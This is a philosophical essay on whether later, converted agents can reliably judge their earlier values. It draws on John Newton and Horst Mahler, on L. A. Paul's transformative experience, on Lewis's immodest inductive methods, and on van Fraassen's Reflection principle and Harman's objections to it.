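# Whether later, more enlightened agents are reliable judges of the values their earlier selves held

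## Conversions, and the question of who may judge them

When people and societies change their values, they usually judge the old ones mistaken. A former slave trader calls the trade a crime, and a country repeals laws that most of its citizens once thought decent. Whether such judgements are reliable is a question in both ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. The question is difficult because a change of values can improve a person or corrupt him, and in either case he may look back on his old self with the same sincerity and relief.

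Here, a *value change* is a change in what an agent cares about for its own sake, rather than in its factual beliefs or the means it chooses. A *conversion* is a large value change after which the agent judges its earlier values mistaken. The *earlier agent* and the *later agent* are the same person or society before and after the change.

### Newton and Mahler

John Newton (1725–1807), the English clergyman who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had been a slave trader. He first saw the coast of Guinea in 1745 and lived there for about eighteen months in a condition close to slavery. His religious awakening began on the voyage home, which ended at Liverpool in May 1748, but he stayed in the trade. He went back to Africa as a ship's mate, took command of a slave ship in 1750 and made three voyages as captain. He left the coast for the last time in 1754, and he stopped because he fell ill just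 before sailing on a fourth voyage he had fitted out, not for reasons of conscience.

In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, a 1788 pamphlet supporting abolition, Newton called the trade "a business at which my heart now shudders". He was quite specific about his earlier attitude. He had long found the work disagreeable, but he "never had a scruple upon this head at the time", and no friend had ever suggested one. He had believed that Providence had assigned him this work. He also warned readers that he was writing more than thirty-three years later and could not always separate what he had seen from what he had only heard.

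Martin writes in *Two Curates, Two Baptists, and a Poet*, an essay on the abolitionists of Newton's parish of Olney, that when Newton first repented of his sins, he put blasphemy at the head of the list, not slave trading. Martin adds that in 1793 Newton wrote that his heart had never been "more warm and fixed" than on his last two voyages to Africa. So Newton changed twice. He first became devout but remained a slave trader, and he publicly attacked the trade forty years after the first change.

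Horst Mahler (1936–2025) was a West Berlin lawyer who defended the leaders of the student left. In October 1968 he represented Andreas Baader, who was on trial for setting off home-made bombs in two Frankfurt department stores. *From one extreme to another* (Kundnani, 2003), a profile based on interviews with Mahler, reports that he argued in court that Baader was rebelling against a generation of parents who had stood by while the Nazis murdered millions. In 1970 Mahler, Baader and others founded the Red Army Faction, a left-wing armed group. The group killed 34 people, according to the Associated Press obituary *Horst Mahler, a German Holocaust denier who was once a far-left militant* (2025). Police arrested Mahler in October 1970, and he left prison in 1980. He began to express right-wing views publicly in late 1997, joined the far-right National Democratic Party in 2000, and was later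 convicted several times, sometimes for Holocaust denial.

At a weekend retreat for planning a "Fourth Reich", Kundnani watched Mahler kiss a ring that Heinrich Himmler had given to the widow of a Dutch wartime official. When the two men spoke at Mahler's home, Mahler named one turning point, which was studying Hegel's *Logic* in prison. He had come to think that Marx misunderstood it, and this freed him from the Marxist theory of revolution. But he would not agree that he had changed sides. "One changes, and at the same time one remains the same," he said. He said the enemy had always been the United States, and that the people who had really changed were his old comrades, who were by then ministers in the German government.

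Mahler is therefore not simply a convert, and at least one biographer partly agrees with him. In the doctoral dissertation *Horst Mahler*, Fischer (2014) argues for a long-hidden continuity rather than a "spectacular conversion". On Fischer's reading, Mahler tried in every phase of his politics to relieve the German nation of guilt for the Nazi crimes, and used anti-Americanism and antisemitism for that purpose, first on the left and later on the right. Fischer may well be right about his motives, but Mahler is still a convert on the question of how to regard the Nazi generation. In 1968 he accused the people who had let the murders happen, and by 2003 he was honouring the people who had organised them. He made the 1968 accusation in a defence speech, which doesn't always express the lawyer's own beliefs, but he followed these clients underground, which suggests that he shared theirs.

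### The inference

Most people who read Newton's pamphlet today take his side against his younger self. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The later agent knows more than the earlier agent did.
2. The later agent rejects a value that the earlier agent held.
3. So the old value was mistaken.

Newton and Mahler could both offer every step of the argument. By 1788 Newton had observed the trade for nine years, reflected for three decades and seen a public campaign lay out the evidence. He rejected his old willingness to buy and sell people and concluded that the trade "was always unjustifiable". Mahler had seen the armed struggle from the inside and spent ten years in prison, where he read a good deal of Hegel. He rejected the condemnation of his parents' generation that he had voiced in 1968, and could likewise conclude that it was a mistake. Nearly everyone accepts Newton's conclusion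 and rejects Mahler's, though the two arguments have the same form.

The argument is not valid for either man, because steps 1 and 2 can both be true while step 3 is false. It needs the further premise that when a better-informed agent gives up a value, the value is mistaken, or at least probably mistaken. Defenders of a later agent's authority need to support that premise, and the agent's own satisfaction with the change is very little support, as discussed in a later section.

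One might answer that Mahler fails at step 1, because he denied the Holocaust and so knew less in 2003 than in 1968 about the subject that mattered most. This is true, and it is useful because anyone can check it without first deciding whose values are better. But it does not settle the case. In 2004 a Berlin court barred Mahler from practising law and cited, among other things, his statement that reason was at work in the destruction of the Jews. Although approval of the Holocaust is hard to reconcile with denial of it, a man capable of approval is wrong about more than history. He might still approve after someone corrected all his factual errors.

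Step 3 is also a weaker conclusion than the one converts usually draw. Even a sound argument of this form would show only that the old value was mistaken, not that the new one is any better. People sometimes leave one bad creed for a worse one. Mahler did, though he was probably right to give up the Red Army Faction's theory of revolution.

### What sort of change it was

How hard the inference is to assess depends on what changed. Sometimes only a factual belief changed. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, an essay on whether human values are fixed, imagines someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box at hand because she thinks it contains some. When she learns that the box is empty, she loses interest in it. Her behaviour changes, but she still cares about the same things, so this is not a value change in the sense defined above. Brewer, in informal notes on changes in one's own values,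 suspects that a great many supposed differences of value are differences in factual belief.

In other cases the agent refines a value it already holds. Ammann's example is Clara, who at first takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things. Later she comes to think it also rules out deceiving people with literally true statements. She still values honesty, but has a fuller view of what it requires.

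In replacement, the agent gives up one value and takes on another that governs the same matter. Ammann gives the example of Anna, who stops eating meat because she has come to hold new values about the moral standing of animals. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel 2025) describes a replacement across a whole society, from a scheme of values built on chastity and fidelity to one built on sexual freedom and expression.

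Only replacement raises the full problem, because in the other cases the earlier agent's own values give it a reason to accept the correction. The woman with the yellow box would have lost interest a day sooner if someone had told her that it was empty, since her earlier and later values recommend the same response to that fact. The earlier Clara can also follow the later Clara's argument: if she objected to lying because it leaves people with false beliefs, the same objection applies to a misleading truth. But someone who cares about chastity for its own sake would see a loss in a later society that had stopped caring about it, while a member of that society would see the earlier concern as a repression that people were right to throw off. Both may be consistent and well informed, and nothing they share on the subject settles which of them is right.

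These boundaries are less firm than the examples suggest. Ammann points out that Clara could have developed her idea of honesty differently, for instance by deciding that some white lies are acceptable, or that telling the truth reluctantly does not count. If several refinements were open to her, her original value alone is not enough to justify the one she reached. Some changes also involve no rejection of earlier values. Ammann's Bob keeps his courage and adds compassion, and Nickel describes a teenager of the 1990s who picks up the values of the early internet, such as open access, in a setting so new that he had no older values about it. The inference does not apply in such cases, because step 2 is missing.

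After any change of values, a sceptic can claim that the agent's fundamental values never changed and that the agent only found a better way to serve them, provided those values are described vaguely enough. Ammann considers Garry, who learns to love poetry. Someone could say that he valued pleasure all along and has found a new source of it. If that were true of everyone, each conversion would only correct a factual belief, and the problem would largely disappear. But a theory that posits hidden values without identifying them in advance cannot predict anything. Ammann makes a similar complaint about the idea that children already have their adult values in a latent form. Mahler's "one remains the same" has this defect. He opposed an enemy throughout his life, but nobody who knew that in 1968 could have predicted from it that he would end up at a neo-Nazi retreat.

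Newton pleaded ignorance, but he can hardly have been ignorant of the facts, since the pamphlet describes floggings and thumbscrews that he saw himself. On its title page he put Christ's instruction to treat others as one would have them treat oneself, a rule that a devout captain in 1750 would have readily accepted. Newton came to apply that rule more widely and to give the captives' claims more weight. Nickel cites a 1967 list by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher of the ways in which values shift, and two of them fit here: people extend a value to new things, and people rank one value higher against others. By that description Newton mostly refined what he already believed, so the captain and the abolitionist he became had a good deal of common ground on which to argue, whereas the Mahler of 1968 and the Mahler of 2003 had very little.

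### Better by which standard

*Progress* is a value change that leaves the agent with better values, and *corruption* is one that leaves it with worse values, whether or not the agent notices. Using either word means judging one set of values to be better than another, and Brewer asks "by whose lights" that judgment is made.

The comparison is easy to miss because people often describe a change of values by its direction, saying that the values became more inclusive, more devout or more national. Newton's concern widened to include people he had kept in irons, and Mahler's narrowed to his own nation. Someone who already prizes inclusiveness will hear the description of Newton as praise, but it takes a separate argument to show that his change was good.

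If a change is judged by the earlier agent's values, replacing a value will nearly always count as corruption, since an agent that values something for its own sake will regard a future self who has stopped valuing it as worse in that respect. One exception is aspiration, where a person approves of the change in advance. Ammann cites the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes an aspirant as someone trying to acquire a value she can so far only half appreciate, such as a person learning to enjoy fine cooking. As far as the record shows, neither Newton nor Mahler aspired to become what he became.

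The same changes will nearly always count as progress when measured by the later agent's values. Newton's change and Mahler's both pass this test, so it cannot distinguish between them.

The remaining possibility is a standard independent of both the earlier and the later self. By such a standard, Newton's conversion could count as progress and Mahler's as corruption, as most people want, even if both men had died content. Anyone who appeals to this standard has to say what it is and how anyone could know what it requires.

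A person's metaethics determines which of these standards they can use. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody thinks or wants. They can use the independent standard in its strongest form and say that the slave trade was wrong in 1750, when the captain had no scruples about it, and that the abolitionist found this out. They can still treat the earlier and later agents' judgments as evidence, though either agent may be mistaken.

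A subjectivist holds that moral claims are true or false depending on an individual's attitudes. In the simplest version, "slave trading is wrong" is true for Newton when Newton disapproves of it. The subjectivist must then say whether to use the earlier agent's values or the later agent's. "Newton got better" means that he moved closer to the speaker's attitudes, and Mahler can say the same of himself just as truly. Some subjectivists try to avoid this problem by appealing to an improved version of the agent, fully informed and clear-headed, whose attitudes would override those of both actual selves. That gives them something like an independent standard, but they then have to say which changes count as improvements.

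For a relativist, moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a society or some other framework. Newton's trade was permissible by the standards of British merchants in 1750 and an atrocity by those of present-day Britain. A relativist can apply either set if she says which one she is using, and she can also say that a society has come to live up more fully to standards it already professed. But she cannot say that the later standards are better without qualification. She also has to decide whose standards count as the society's. Nickel warns against picturing a whole population swapping one scheme for another. During the sexual revolution in the United States, many evangelicals and many African Americans went through quite different changes from the one usually described, so "what Americans came to think" does not identify a single later judge.

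Someone can want a standard independent of both agents without being a realist. Nickel contrasts realist accounts of moral progress, on which people have gradually come closer to universal moral truths, with Philip Kitcher's pragmatist account. Kitcher counts a change as progress when, in an ideal conversation among those who dissented from the old arrangement, more of them would accept the new one. This test looks promising for Newton, because the people in the hold would take part in the conversation. It also helps against Mahler, because the people his draft laws would have banned from the new Reich would take part too. But whoever applies the test must first decide who takes part and what makes the conversation ideal, and the earlier and later Mahler would disagree sharply about both.

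Both converts talked like realists. Newton did not write that the slave trade had become wrong, or that it was wrong for him. Mahler told his audience at the retreat that they would go to prison for the sake of the truth. Each man believed he had discovered something that had always been true. A realist who wants to credit only one of them needs evidence independent of their conviction.

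## Why a convert's approval of the conversion proves little

Newton's change and Mahler's both count as progress by the values each man ended up with. This was almost inevitable, because a person has to judge a change in his values by the values he has now, and those came from the change.

A convert's approval of his conversion is a form of *self-endorsement*, which means using one's values to judge those same values and the process that produced them. Anyone who values something for its own sake wants people to pursue it, and so is glad to be pursuing it himself. He then has a reason to be glad of whatever led him to it, whether that was an argument, an illness or ten years of reading in prison. All of this would follow even if the thing were not worth pursuing.

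Some converts do disapprove of their conversion. A man who came to love honesty because someone lied to him may welcome the change and still resent the lie. Someone who leaves his parents' religion and later decides that people ought to keep their parents' religion must think he was wrong to leave. But he is under some pressure to change again, and he will probably settle only when he reaches values by which he did nothing wrong. So the values that last, whether good or bad, tend to be ones that lead people to approve of having adopted them.

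### Satisfied vampires

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies what she calls transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her 2014 book on the subject, all your friends have become vampires and urge you to join them. Their interests and views used to be like yours, but now they say that they would never go back and that a mere human cannot understand why. Paul thinks it suspect to rely on this testimony alone, because your friends now have the preferences of vampires.

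If the bite makes people love being vampires, they would all say they love it whether or not it had improved their lives, so the vampires' agreement proves little. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, compares them to people who have had a frontal lobotomy, who she says all seem content afterwards. Nobody thinks their contentment is a good reason to have one. She argues that when the experience itself makes people glad of it, they have no independent way of evaluating whether it was right for them.

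People can also come to approve of a choice without any great change in their values. In the discussion after Paul's 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, Molly Crockett pointed to psychological evidence that people come to prefer what they have chosen. A convert who took a deliberate step, such as joining a church or a party, may approve of it partly because they chose it.

Approval can be uninformative even when it is neither confused nor deluded. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. If she has one now, she will love it and be glad she did, but if she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. If she reasoned from her future gladness, she would conclude both that she should conceive now and that she should wait. Harman thinks the girl should wait, but also that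 a woman who did not wait can be perfectly reasonable in being glad of it, because she loves a particular child who would not otherwise exist. The girl does not yet have that reason, since she has no such child to love while she is still deciding.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same difficulty in law. One way to evaluate a legal intervention is to ask whether it leaves people better off in their own judgment. They argue that this test gives no unique answer when a choice transforms the chooser, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

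### Procedures that recommend themselves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the argument a more general form. He is discussing the theory that what is valuable for a person depends on what an improved version of that person would value. The theory has to say which procedures count as improvements. Carlsmith objects to counting any procedure that the person who came out of it would choose, because this kind of approval is far too easy to obtain. If a procedure leaves someone with certain values, then by those values it did him a service, since it led him to pursue what he now thinks worth pursuing. Someone who could brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as an awakening. A great many incompatible procedures would qualify, and some would produce values with hardly any connection to what the person cares about now.

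David Lewis had found a related problem in the theory of evidence. An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to set how strongly one believes things. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis points out that one can use such a method to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including itself. He calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He compares this to consumer magazines ranking consumer magazines, where readers would have to know which magazine to trust before the rankings could tell them. He also borrows a story about a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether it is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". He concludes that immodesty is "too easy to come by".

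Lewis still thinks immodesty has some value. If a method rates a rival as more accurate than itself, anyone who trusts the method should switch to the rival. Immodesty is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for a method to deserve stable trust.

One might hope that self-recommendation would tell us more where it is rare. Lewis examined a case in which it is as rare as it could be. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of inductive methods that differ only in a number, λ, which measures how cautiously they learn from experience. Suppose that things come in *k* kinds, and that a sample of *s* things contains *sᵢ* of kind *i*. The probability that the next thing is of kind *i* is then

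(*sᵢ* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

In effect, one adds λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, to the real ones. Suppose balls are either red or black, and the only ball drawn so far was red. The probability that the next ball is red is then two thirds if λ is 2, and 1 if λ is 0.

Lewis proved that, on Carnap's measure of accuracy (the average squared error of estimated frequencies), exactly one method in the family is immodest (most accurate by its own estimates) for any given sample. That method has λ = 0 if the sample is empty or everything in it is of one kind. Someone using it after drawing one red ball would be certain that the next ball will be red. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and blamed the measure of accuracy or the narrow choice of methods. His result is a reason for caution about a convert's approval of the conversion, because even a very selective test of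 self-endorsement can pick out a bad candidate.

### How much approval is worth

Bayes' rule measures the strength of such evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

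Suppose that 60% of conversions are progress and 40% are corruption, that 95% of people approve of their conversion after progress, and that 90% approve of it after corruption. These invented figures leave out conversions that make a person neither better nor worse. The prior odds of progress are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1.58, or a probability of 61%, so learning that a convert approves raises the probability of progress by about one percentage point.

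Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 converts, 600 have changed for the better, and 570 of them approve. The other 400 have changed for the worse, and 360 of them approve. So 570 of the 930 converts who approve, or 61%, have changed for the better.

The remaining 70 regret their conversion, 30 after progress and 40 after corruption. If a convert expresses regret, the probability of corruption rises from 40% to 57%. Regret moves the estimate further than approval does because it is unusual and, in this example, twice as common after corruption as after progress.

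Other figures would give other results. The table keeps the 60% prior and changes only how often people approve.

| Approve after progress | Approve after corruption | Probability of progress, given approval | Probability of corruption, given regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| 95% | 94% | 60% | 44% |
| 95% | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 85% | 95% | 57% | 18% |

The conclusion about approval is fairly robust. As long as at least 90% of corrupted converts approve of their conversion, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.9, and approval cannot raise a prior of 60% above 62.5%. Approval becomes useful evidence only if corrupted people often notice what has happened to them, as in the third row. Many addicts do notice, and wish that they had never started. People who convert to a political or religious creed seem less likely to recognize a change for the worse, because a creed usually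 includes an account of why one was right to adopt it.

The figure for regret is much more fragile because it depends on the ratio of two small numbers that nobody has measured. In the last row, regret is even evidence that the change was good. That row would be realistic if good changes tended to make people self-critical and bad ones tended to make them certain. A convert's satisfaction would then be slight evidence against the change.

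Regret about a conversion can also be weak evidence, because people who regret one have often gone through a second. A man who leaves a sect and calls his years in it a delusion is judging them by the values he acquired on leaving. His regret about joining is therefore also approval of having left, and should be discounted for the same reason as any convert's approval. Regret is stronger evidence when the person still holds the values the conversion gave him and judges by them that it was a mistake. This case is the closer parallel to Lewis's method that recommends a rival.

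### Approval that might count for more

Some converts' approval looks more impressive than most. A fair test is whether a sincere fanatic, someone who holds terrible values wholeheartedly and gains nothing by pretending, could offer the same approval.

The most obvious candidate is approval that persists when it goes against the convert's own interests. In the example, 400 of every 1,000 converts changed for the worse. Suppose that 200 of them adopted their new values for personal advantage and would drop them if they became a disadvantage, while none of the 600 who improved would do so. Of the 800 converts who would persist, 600, or 75%, would have changed for the better, up from 60%. This improvement comes entirely from removing the opportunists. The sincere fanatics all remain, because willingness to suffer for a view is good evidence that someone holds it but poor evidence that it is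 right. Mahler does better on this test than Newton. Mahler kept his views through several criminal convictions, whereas Newton had long since left the slave trade when he attacked it, and abolition threatened none of his income, although his pamphlet did expose his own part in the trade.

A convert who admits losses may also seem more credible, because the admission suggests that he can still see what his earlier self saw, something converts often can't do. According to a New Statesman piece on Paul's example, the vampires see things that might make a human miserable as a vampire, such as the diet of blood, as inevitable or even beneficial. So a vampire who said she missed the sun and that humans were right to love it would deserve more attention than her vampire friends.

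Even so, admitting a loss does not show that the change was worth it. Harman's young mother can grant that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still be glad that she didn't. Her gladness is separate from her judgement of the alternatives, and the judgement is more useful to anyone facing the same choice. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about the value of the experience. She also discusses the objection that parents' gladness about their children makes them unreliable witnesses. A parent who can separate that gladness from her judgement of the alternatives is less open to the objection.

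A fanatic can also admit losses, often with pride. He will list the friends, career and comforts he gave up, because sacrifice proves his devotion. He rarely admits that his old values got something right that his new ones leave out. This admission is harder to fake and probably less common among fanatics, so it deserves some weight. But a convert can see exactly what was good in his old way of life and still be wrong to have given it up.

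Agreement among converts can be strong evidence if their approvals are independent. With the original figures, one approving convert raises the probability of progress from 60% to 61%. Ten independent approvals of the same kind of change would raise it to 72%, because ten likelihood ratios of about 1.06 multiply to about 1.7. But the vampires' approvals are not independent. Being bitten explains all of them, so ten satisfied vampires provide little more evidence than one. Fanatical movements can also produce thousands of satisfied members who heard the same speeches and read the same books, and most of the members who came to regret joining have left, so asking the current members misses them.

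Converts make a stronger case for a view when they reached it by different routes, without influencing one another. A fanatic will find it harder, though not impossible, to point to such agreement. A creed that flatters its followers, for instance by telling them their nation is superior to others, may attract people by many routes whether or not it is true.

### Why this does not discredit every change of mind

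The argument so far may seem to discredit corrections of factual beliefs too. Someone who comes to think that the earth goes round the sun judges his old belief by his new one when he says he used to be wrong. If such judgements are worthless, nobody could claim to have learned anything.

By contrast, people can often check a factual correction without relying on the new belief. Suppose a ship's mate adopts a new way of calculating longitude and decides that his old method put the ship in the wrong place. His confidence in the new method is no better evidence than the vampire's enthusiasm. But the new method also predicts that land will appear at dawn, and when it does, a shipmate who still trusts the old method can see it too. If land would appear on time nine times in ten with a sound method and one time in ten with an unsound one, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a single on-time landfall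 raises the probability that the new method is sound from 60% to 93%.

Every check relies on some assumptions. Lewis argued that people need some inductive method even to estimate which methods are accurate, and the two sailors have to trust their eyes and expect a method that worked yesterday to work tomorrow. Their check is good enough because they share these assumptions and none of them is the belief in dispute. When a new belief includes an excuse for every failed prediction, as many conspiracy theories do, it can't be checked this way, and the believer's sense of having seen through the old view should get as little weight as a convert's.

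Ethics has some checks of this kind, because many moral views depend partly on factual claims that can turn out to be false. If a convert to harsh punishment says it will reduce crime, crime figures may show he is wrong, and people who disagree with him about punishment can check the same figures. But if he then says criminals deserve harsh treatment whatever its effects, the figures no longer bear on his view.

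Another test is to apply a convert's principle to cases he did not have in mind when he adopted it, including cases in which he would be the one to suffer. This exposes people who hold a principle only while it favours them. The captain could have tested himself this way with the rule that Newton later put on his title page. A consistent fanatic would still pass, because he would accept the consequences even for himself.

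People who never went through the conversion can also provide evidence. The captives in Newton's ships did not need to become abolitionists to object to their treatment, so self-endorsement cannot explain why they agreed with his later views. They had an obvious interest in the matter, but so did the merchants, and a neutral inquirer would at least have to hear both sides. To use this evidence while he was a captain, Newton would have had to treat the captives' objections as a reason to stop, and he did not.

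A moral realist may reply that people can sometimes simply see that an act is wrong, much as the sailors see the coast. Even if they can, the two sailors see the same coast whichever method they favour. Newton's case is different because he saw that the trade was wrong only after his values had changed, so his seeing it is not an independent check on that change.

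## When an earlier agent should defer to its later self

People can often foresee that they will approve of a conversion once it has happened. A woman about to join a religious community, for example, may know that nearly everyone who joins comes to share its values and is glad of it. If she expects to be wiser in a year, perhaps she should adopt those values now, or at least count her future gladness as a reason to join. Philosophers have studied this kind of deference most closely for beliefs.

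### Trusting one's future beliefs

Suppose a patient somehow knows that tomorrow's test results will leave her almost certain that she has an infection. She should be almost certain tonight. In "Belief and the Will" (1984) the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a general rule, which he called Reflection. Let *P*₀ stand for a person's credences now and *P*₁ for her credences at some later time, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For any claim *H* and any number *r*,

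*P*₀(*H* | *P*₁(*H*) = *r*) = *r*.

The vertical bar means "supposing that". Supposing that she will later be 70% confident of *H*, she should now be 70% confident of it.

People rarely know what their later credence will be, but they can assign a probability to each possibility. The *reflection principle* requires a person's present credence to equal the average of her possible later credences, each weighted by its probability. A person who follows van Fraassen's rule meets this requirement.

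Van Fraassen defended his rule with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each seem fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee that she loses money. Suppose a woman gives *H* a probability of 20% today and is certain that she will give it 90% in a year. Today she thinks £20 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if *H* is true, so she sells one to a bookmaker. In a year she thinks £90 is a fair price and buys the ticket back. She loses £70 whether or not *H* is true, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about *H*. If she only thinks she might reach 90%, he can add a small side bet on whether she will, so that she also loses money if she doesn't.

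Even so, the rule gives bad advice in some cases. Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, criticised both the rule and the betting argument for it. In his best-known example, a drug makes people confident that they can fly. Someone about to take it knows she will soon believe she can fly, but this gives her no reason to believe it now. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, similarly argues that people are right to discount in advance any opinions they will form when drunk, for instance about whether they can drive home. In an example from William Talbott (1991), a man who has just eaten spaghetti is certain that he ate it, and he should stay certain even though he knows that in a year he will have forgotten and will only be able to guess.

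A bookmaker could still take money from the woman with the drug by buying her flying ticket cheaply today and selling it back to her for more tomorrow. So either she is irrational today, which is hard to believe, or the betting argument proves less than it seems to. Briggs, a philosopher who works on probability, takes the second view and distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. *Diachronic Dutch Books* explains the distinction with two people. One believes a contradiction and is therefore incoherent. The other falsely believes that he believes a contradiction. He doubts himself, but his beliefs may be consistent. Similarly, someone who expects the drug to disrupt her reasoning doubts her future self but is not incoherent.

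*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) attacks the argument more directly. The usual way to update on evidence is to conditionalise, which means adopting, on learning *E*, the credence in *H* that one previously had supposing *E*. The paper concludes that breaking van Fraassen's rule does not by itself expose a person to a sure loss if she conditionalises and her credences obey the laws of probability. The argument to the contrary depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. People who update in some other way can still face a sure loss even without those assumptions.

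Van Fraassen did not give up the rule. According to *Reflections on reflection* (1994), he connected it with voluntarism, the view that stating a credence is making a commitment rather than describing one's own mind. On this view, saying "I am 20% confident, and in a year I'll be 90% confident for no good reason" is odd in much the same way as making a promise while announcing that one will break it. Van Fraassen (1995) replied, this time without Dutch books, to critics whose examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. Voluntarism is less convincing for someone who expects a drug or a skilled recruiter to change her mind than for someone who expects to make up her own, since she can reasonably treat the changed opinion as a symptom of that influence.

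In the 2009 article *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs restricts the rule to people who are certain that they will update by conditionalising on true evidence. This version does not depend on a betting argument, because it follows from the laws of probability and a few idealising assumptions. It also explains the exceptions, since a drugged person is not responding to evidence and a person who forgets is losing it. For people who are not certain they will update this way, Briggs adds a correction for the distortion they expect.

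### A year with a creed

Suppose a woman gives a creed's moral teaching a 20% chance of being true and plans to spend a year in its community. If she expects the year only to teach her things, her possible later credences must average 20%. She might, for instance, expect to leave at 90% with probability 1/8 and at 10% with probability 7/8:

(1/8 × 90%) + (7/8 × 10%) = 11.25% + 8.75% = 20%.

She can still predict that she will probably leave more sceptical than she came. But a move towards the creed, though seven times less likely, would be seven times as large, so her expected change is zero. She cannot consistently expect to learn and also expect to move one way on average.

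Now suppose she is certain to leave at 90%. If she thinks good evidence will bring her there, she should move to 90% now, because she already knows where the evidence leads. If she has good reason to stay at 20%, she does not regard the coming change as learning. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves more generally that a shift from one set of credences to several possible later sets can be represented as conditioning on evidence if and only if the earlier and later credences satisfy a general form of the reflection principle.

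However, a change can be representable as learning without being learning. Suppose the community rolls an eight-sided die for each guest and brainwashes her up to 90% if it lands on one and down to 10% otherwise. Her expected later credence is still 20%, although she has learned nothing about the creed. This case violates van Fraassen's original formula, which requires her to be 90% confident of the creed on the supposition that the die sends her to 90%, when she should still be only 20% confident. Checking the average can therefore rule out pure learning but cannot confirm it.

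Most real communities probably do some teaching and some pressing. Suppose that the evidence alone would again leave her at 90% with probability 1/8 and at 10% with probability 7/8. But friendship and repetition would carry three out of every seven people in the second group up to 90% as well, whether or not the creed is true. Out of eight possible years, then, one brings her to 90% through evidence, three bring her there through pressure, and four leave her at 10%. Supposing that she ends at 90%, her credence now should be

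(1/4 × 90%) + (3/4 × 10%) = 30%.

Her future conviction is some evidence for the creed, because it would raise her credence from 20% to 30%, but it is much weaker evidence than she will think at the time. In Briggs's terms, she should correct her future credence downward by 60 percentage points.

None of this counts against education. A student who starts a geology degree doubting that continents move may know that nearly all geology graduates believe it. If she trusts the degree, she should largely believe it before the first lecture, and the lectures will then give her the details and the reasons. The woman joining the community could reason the same way if she trusted it as the student trusts the geologists. But being able to predict a change in belief does not show that the change is an improvement. Even if everyone who joins becomes more devout, that is a reason to become devout only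 for someone who already has grounds for thinking that the year improves people's judgement.

The earlier agent can be wrong about those grounds. If someone had told Newton in 1750 that he would one day condemn the slave trade, he might have blamed bad company or a failing mind and stayed in the trade. Mahler, told in 1968 where he would end up, could have reasoned the same way and been right. Each man would have had to judge the change by what he believed at the time.

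### Expecting to be glad

The creed example relies on the moral realist view that a moral teaching is true or false and that people can learn about it. But converts also come to care about different things, and it is less obvious that a person should care now about whatever she will care about later.

Harman starts from ordinary reasoning that seems sound. She is choosing between working on a paper for the evening and watching a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. A principle she calls Reflection for Desires would explain why this reasoning makes sense. The principle is that a person should already have a preference if she reasonably expects that she will have it later, that it will be a reasonable one, and that she will be no worse placed by then to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

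Harman thinks Reflection for Desires is false. In one of her counterexamples, parents are deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve and would let him understand speech. If they refuse, he will probably grow into a happy deaf man whose friendships and character owe a great deal to his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and will not wish he had become someone completely different. Their attitude would be reasonable and would not depend on misleading evidence. The principle therefore implies that if the parents intend to refuse the implant, they should prefer to refuse it. Harman thinks they should prefer to give it to him.

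Her other main counterexample is the fourteen-year-old from the previous section, who can foresee that if she has a child now, she will reasonably be glad she did, but should still prefer to wait.

Harman rejects the objection that love will have warped the judgement of Stevie's parents and made their later preference unreasonable. Like the young mother, they can reasonably prefer the child they have while accepting that the other choice would have been better, in their case even for the child. But while Stevie is a baby, he does not yet have the character they will love him for, so that love cannot justify their choice. A new attachment can therefore make a preference reasonable later without making it reasonable earlier.

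Harman thinks a reflection principle might hold for beliefs but fail for desires. Beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same, so a better-informed later self can serve as an expert on it. But people come to love different people over time, which changes what they can reasonably prefer.

Like the girl, Stevie's parents may be glad whichever option they choose. Harman argues that people in this position can still choose wrongly. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that having a child now would be unreasonable, even though she would be glad of it. Harman also denies that people should simply choose whatever would make them gladder, because that can be the worse choice. She imagines Mary, who has four children, is only just coping, and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the fifth child, she would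 find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent.

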